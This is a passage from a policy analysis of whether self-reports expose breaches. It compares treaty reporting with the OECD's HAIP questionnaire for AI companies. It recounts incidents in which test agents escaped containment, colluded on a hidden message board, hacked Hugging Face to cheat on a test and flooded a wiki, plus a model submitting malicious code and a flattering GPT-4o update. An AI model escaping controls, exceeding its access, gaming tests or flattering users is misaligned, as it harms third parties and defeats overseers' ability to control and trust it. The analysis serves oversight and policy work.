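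They also calculated that if reviewed states had an unmeasured advantage of more than about 0.1 units, the effect would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That is around two-fifths of the estimated effect, and a state determined to reform could plausibly have such an advantage. The study makes it more likely than not that repeated reviews help, but it is far from proving it.

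The study is also weak evidence about reports that nobody reviews, such as a document that a state simply posts on a website. Creamer and Simmons measured the effect of the whole process, including public questioning by experts, shadow reports and published recommendations. They expect the process to work less well in stable autocracies, where campaigners risk repression if they speak up.

### What separates the cases

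Four conditions help to explain why some reports led to the discovery of a breach and others did not.

| Case | Measurable quantities | Evidence outside the state's control | Questioning by experts | Likely response to an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Few | Defectors | No regular procedure | Exposure of a secret state programme |
| Iraqi nuclear work before 1991 | Yes, for declared material | Little until after the war | Mostly limited to declared sites | Pressure to give up the programme |
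| Syrian chemical weapons | Yes | Samples and site visits | Extensive | Loss of weapons and blame for attacks |
| HCFC and HFC limits | Yes | Trading partners' figures | Yes | Usually a plan and help; trade suspension for North Korea |
| CFC-11 | Yes | Atmospheric measurements | Yes | Action against illegal factories |
| Torture | Some | Victims and campaigners | Regular and public | Criticism and recommendations |

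Quantities are useful because a reader can compare them with a limit, an earlier report or somebody else's records. A description of a laboratory is harder to check, since a laboratory that makes vaccines may have much the same staff and equipment as one that develops weapons. But quantities can also be falsely reassuring. Countries reported almost no CFC-11 production, and for several years nobody had grounds to dispute the figures.

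Evidence from outside the states' own reports did most to expose the hidden breaches. Such evidence can also improve reports before anyone checks them against it, because an importer who knows that the exporter will record a shipment has less to gain by leaving it out of its own report. Expert questioning adds most when the experts already have evidence of this kind. In Syria, experts could challenge the government with samples and its own production records, and it admitted to thousands of munitions, but it kept others hidden at sites the experts had not visited.

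Help works for governments that want to comply but can't. It gave Saint Vincent a reason to be open about its excess and a way to reduce it. Assad's government also received help with its declaration, but technical advice could not make it willing to tell the truth.

These six cases can't show how much each condition matters on its own, because the breaches were so different. Importing too much refrigerant is embarrassing, whereas hiding nerve agent after a massacre could lead to sanctions, war or a criminal trial. Governments might decide whether to report a breach honestly based on these consequences, however well or badly the treaty is designed. Copying the Montreal Protocol's forms and funding may therefore not produce the same candour about a more serious breach.

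North Korea may soon provide some evidence about how punishment affects reporting. It reported an excess for 2024 even though the parties had warned it more than once that they might suspend its treaty rights. By mid-July 2026 it had not sent its data for 2025, but neither had 84 other parties. If North Korea stops reporting altogether, the suspension will have deprived the other parties of their main source of information about its production.

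## Would an AI company's report show that its safeguards had failed?

A company could answer the OECD's questions on the Hiroshima Code truthfully and in full without revealing a serious failure. The sections on risk, security, transparency and governance have many questions about how a company handles incidents, but none about whether it has had one. One serious incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had filed a HAIP report in 2025, and the OECD published OpenAI's second report in October 2026.

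### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an unknown but sophisticated agent had hacked its servers, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. The models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. They did not steal customer data.

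OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI published its own 38-page account on 26 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026).

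OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says OpenAI's teams failed to raise the alarm. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog summary, quoted in the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, it wrote "should have". OpenAI therefore admitted a fault in the blog summary, but in the technical report it admitted only that a better outcome was possible.

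### What OpenAI had told the OECD

The OECD published OpenAI's second HAIP report on 2 October 2026, eleven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. We could not obtain the text of that report or of the Microsoft and Anthropic reports published the same day, so we do not know whether any of them mentions an incident.

If OpenAI's report does not mention the break-in, the omission would be hard to interpret. The OECD labels the report "Q3 2026", a quarter that began on 1 July, but does not show when OpenAI submitted it. OpenAI could have completed the form before anyone outside the company knew of the attack.

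OpenAI's first report, from April 2025, contains several claims that readers can compare with what they learned in 2026:

| What OpenAI reported in April 2025 | What became public in 2026 | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| It conducts "certain types of testing" in highly secure environments | Models escaped from a test environment | No, because OpenAI did not claim that every test was secure |
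| It monitors advanced agents in real time, with systems that "track and enforce safe behavior" | A team saw warning signs in May, but the attack still happened in July | Partly, but the claim was 15 months old |
| It logs significant incidents and reviews their root causes | It investigated the break-in and published a technical report | No |
| It tells the public about incidents "with broader impact" when appropriate | It acknowledged the break-in five days after the victim's disclosure | No, because OpenAI decides what is appropriate |

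OpenAI's claim about monitoring comes closest to being contradicted by later events. OpenAI noticed some of the agents' behaviour but did not stop it, so by July 2026 its systems were better at detecting unsafe behaviour than at preventing it. But the claim was about the systems it used in April 2025, for different models. Those systems may have worked as described then and become inadequate as the agents improved. A reader would need a dated claim about a named system to tell whether OpenAI had exaggerated.

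The other claims were too vague for the break-in to contradict. OpenAI also told the OECD that an independent auditor reviewed its security measures at least once a year. It did not name the auditor or say whether the review covered the environments in which it tests models. Readers cannot tell from the report whether the auditor missed a weakness there or never looked.

### The timing of other failures

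Anthropic's latest HAIP report may also predate a relevant incident. In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said that no harm resulted. The OECD labels Anthropic's report "Q2 2026". If Anthropic finished it by the end of June, it could not have mentioned the July test. Anthropic's next report, if it files one, will better show whether the company discloses such incidents.

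An earlier OpenAI failure also came too late for the company to include in its report. In late April 2025, about two weeks after filing its first HAIP report, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The OECD published no other report from OpenAI for nearly 18 months.

OpenAI did mention the failure in its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) quotes OpenAI's comment on how it responds to incidents. OpenAI wrote that it had "successfully utilized" its ability to withdraw a model after finding that the GPT-4o update was "overly flattering or agreeable".

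OpenAI's answer suggests that companies will discuss some failures if they have a natural place to do so. But this failure was already public, and OpenAI could present it as proof that a safeguard had worked. A company would find it much harder to volunteer a failure that the public didn't know about and that it had handled badly.

### The OECD's questions about incidents

The OECD asks about incidents in several parts of version 2.0. In question 3, a company says whether it can receive incident reports from others and share its own, and describes the type of information it shares. In question 23, it says whether it documents the steps it takes after an incident, and it may add when staff must tell senior leaders or outsiders. These questions all concern procedures, so a company that has had ten incidents could give the same answers as one that has had none.

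The wording of the questions also fits the Hugging Face case badly. Question 2.B, on how companies use incident reports, begins "Following deployment", and question 13 covers "post-deployment practices", but OpenAI's agents broke out during internal testing. A company could reasonably leave such an incident out of both answers, although it may be more dangerous than most mistakes by a released product.

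Question 8 does cover testing. The OECD lists measures such as isolated test environments, cutting the network off from outside access and restricting connections to the internet. A company can tick a box if the measure applies to just one product, so it could probably tick the same boxes truthfully before and after a break-out.

A failure could even make a company's report look better. Question 13 has a box for companies that analyse the root causes of problems and apply the lessons. A company that has just investigated a break-in can tick that box and describe the outside experts it hired, while a company with better safeguards and no recent incident would have less to write about.

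Under the pilot-stage rules in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the OECD could ask a company for an additional submission between annual reports and remove the company from its brand page for not replying in time. It could therefore have sent OpenAI a few questions in July without changing the form. Whether it did is not public.

The OECD also misses an opportunity to connect the HAIP reports to its incident database, which is on the same website. The list of reports shows only each organisation's name, country, reporting period and publication date. Links from a company's report to database entries about the company would let readers compare its claims with evidence it did not write. Readers would need to treat the entries with caution, because the OECD uses AI to summarise news stories and does not present the entries as its official view. The database also cannot include failures that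 no journalist has discovered.

### How the public learned of the 2026 incidents

News reports in 2026 also covered incidents involving other developers' models and other kinds of failure. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how these incidents came to light. The public learned of them only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and companies that AI agents had breached. None became public through the incident reports that some governments already required from developers.

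The attack on Hugging Face became public because the company noticed it and announced it, without knowing who was responsible. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker security or a stronger wish to avoid publicity, people outside OpenAI might have learned of the attack much later or not at all.

Companies also decide what counts as an incident. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had written about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said it had treated the posts as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, but had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident. It said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing unexpected behaviour, and promised to publish a framework.

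The distinction is reasonable inside a company, since an engineer who studies how models behave may not be the right person to deal with a hacked server, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to disclose. The owner of a website full of unwanted posts has the same interest in knowing who wrote them, whichever team at the company investigates.

### Why the law did not require more

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI, which does not give their reasons. The definition in the law suggests an explanation, because it covers only four kinds of event:

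- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

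Nobody is known to have been hurt, which would rule out the first two, and the damage was far too small for the third. The fourth fits best, but officials may have decided that the agents had not deceived OpenAI in the relevant sense, or that their behaviour did not show a large enough increase in catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines "loss of control" more broadly than California does, including cases where a model evades its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. The break-out seems to fit that definition. A risk that a company has promised to manage can therefore occur without the company having to tell California. OpenAI says in *Pacing our model development* that it has called for updates to SB 53.

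OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, but the text of the notice is not public. GovAI criticizes the EU for not requiring an independent investigation after such a notice, or requiring developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. The wiki episode might not have led to a notice. The EU's code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into either category.

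### What GovAI recommends

The first two of GovAI's seven recommendations to lawmakers would widen the duty to report to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. The wider duty would probably have covered both the break-in and the warning signs in May. If OpenAI had been required to report in May that an agent had reached the internet without permission, someone outside the company could have asked how OpenAI was responding.

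If wider reporting rules counted every blocked attempt as a near miss, regulators would receive more reports than they could read, because developers run enormous numbers of tests and agents often do things their developers did not want. A workable rule might cover only cases in which an agent got past a control, such as a limit on internet access.

GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and rules on what data developers must preserve. The investigations depend on those rules because an investigator cannot reconstruct what an agent did if the company has deleted the logs. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. Hugging Face, for example, could describe its attacker on 16 July but could not name it.

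The sixth recommendation is to test "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. The Montreal Protocol supports this idea, since governments that exceed its limits can usually expect help and often report the excess themselves. But a careless developer could use an early report to escape responsibility for harm it should have prevented. Protecting only the contents of the report, while leaving the company liable for the damage, would reduce that danger but also give the company less reason to be candid.

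Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, regulators would check that they had done so, and other companies would learn the lessons. Sharing lessons is close to the purpose of the HAIP framework, which already has a place where companies could publish them.

### Risks that companies do not mention

An incident can contradict a company's report only if the report covers the risk involved. The study of large companies by Saeri and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech suggests that many never mention the risks behind the 2026 incidents. The study covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. An AI model classified the passages, and people checked every classification.

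A company counted as acknowledging an AI risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. Even by this low standard, the researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%.

They obtained the estimate by weighting the two groups. Each company in the top 100 counted once, and each of the others counted nine times because it represented nine companies of similar rank. Of the top 100, 32 acknowledged no risk. The published estimate implies that 65 of the other 100 did not either:

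(32 × 1 + 65 × 9) ÷ 1,000 = 617 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 62%

Silence from some of these companies is unsurprising, since a mining company that uses AI to schedule maintenance has less to explain than a company that builds the models. The results for developers of general-purpose AI are more worrying. Of the 13 developers, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. Only one of all 100 companies acknowledged risks from several AI agents interacting, which was a central feature of the Hugging Face attack.

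Companies also did not concentrate on the risks that experts consider most severe. There was no clear relationship between how severe 272 specialists rated a risk and how many companies acknowledged it (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). Companies may find discrimination easier to discuss because laws against it are old and company lawyers know what to write. To acknowledge misalignment, a company has to tell investors that its product might pursue unintended goals.

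The study has two limits as evidence about self-reports. The researchers coded public documents such as annual reports and web pages, not answers to the HAIP questionnaire, and companies might be more open when the OECD asks them directly. The sample also left out unlisted developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish a lot about misalignment, so the figure for all leading developers could be considerably higher than 15%.

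### What outside checks could add

The smallest change would be to include audit statements in HAIP reports, as Bogen and colleagues proposed in their Brookings study. If one had accompanied OpenAI's 2025 claim about annual security audits, readers would have learned whether anyone had checked that test environments were properly isolated. The statement would not have prevented the break-in, but if the audit had excluded the most dangerous tests, a customer could have asked why.

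Independent graders already compare the safety frameworks in which developers say how they will manage severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so the difficulty of the standard does not fully explain the low scores.

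The researchers found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to determine whether a company had kept a commitment. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Vague wording matters more now that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. Under such a law, a company with precise commitments faces a greater risk of fines than one with vague commitments, unless regulators also set a minimum level of detail.

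Grading can find weak promises but is poor at finding broken ones, because graders mostly read documents that the companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) credited OpenAI with "strong external testing" and a comparatively broad risk assessment. Both judgements may have been fair, but readers could not have learned from them that OpenAI's agents could escape from their test environment that same month. The institute did identify a weakness in who makes decisions at OpenAI, and recommended removing leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

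Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees' access. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

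OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

People in these positions might have noticed the warning signs in May, or heard about them from a colleague. They could also contradict a HAIP report from direct knowledge, which neither the OECD nor an outside grader can do. But they would have less independence and authority than bank examiners. A bank cannot choose its examiners or negotiate what they look at, and the examiners work for an authority that can order changes. An AI company can presumably decline to invite its evaluators back, which gives the evaluators a reason to avoid unnecessary conflict.

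The agreed scope of an investigation may matter more than the right to publish, because an evaluator who is free to publish everything it finds may still never see the most important events. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* reports that in the Hugging Face case, METR's investigation did not cover the agents' final attack, which was on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Readers of an embedded evaluator's report should therefore first check what the company excluded from the investigation.

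The OECD could connect this work to the HAIP framework by asking each developer to link to every outside evaluation of its latest model and to state whether it has redacted or delayed any of them. This would require no judgement from OECD staff. If a developer omitted an evaluation, the evaluator could say so publicly.

### Learning or policing?

Defenders of the HAIP framework can reply that it is unfair to judge it by whether it reveals failures, because it was built for learning, not policing. The OECD says that taking part contributes to "a shared understanding of organisational practices", and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists benefits within participating organisations. Companies might also stop volunteering if the OECD used their answers to accuse them. A questionnaire that helps a small firm set up its first incident procedure is useful even if it would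 never reveal a break-in at OpenAI.

The OECD has no inspectors and no power to fine anyone, and the EU AI Office is better equipped to act as a regulator. But the OECD's framework is also meant for monitoring. In its instructions for the first version, the OECD described the questionnaire as a tool to "monitor and support" the application of the Code, and it restated the monitoring purpose when it launched version 2.0 (OECD, 2026).

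If reports are meant to help developers learn from one another, that is also a reason to ask about failures. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI wrote that the lessons "extend to the entire AI industry". Another developer would learn more from an account of how the agents' activity went unchallenged for weeks than from a box ticked to confirm that test environments are isolated.

The OECD could therefore add one question asking model developers whether any of their systems got past a safeguard in the past year, including during testing, and what they changed. It could leave out details that would help attackers and accept links to reports companies had already published. Some companies would answer vaguely, and others might refuse. A false "no" would at least be a definite statement that a victim, an employee or an embedded evaluator could later prove wrong.
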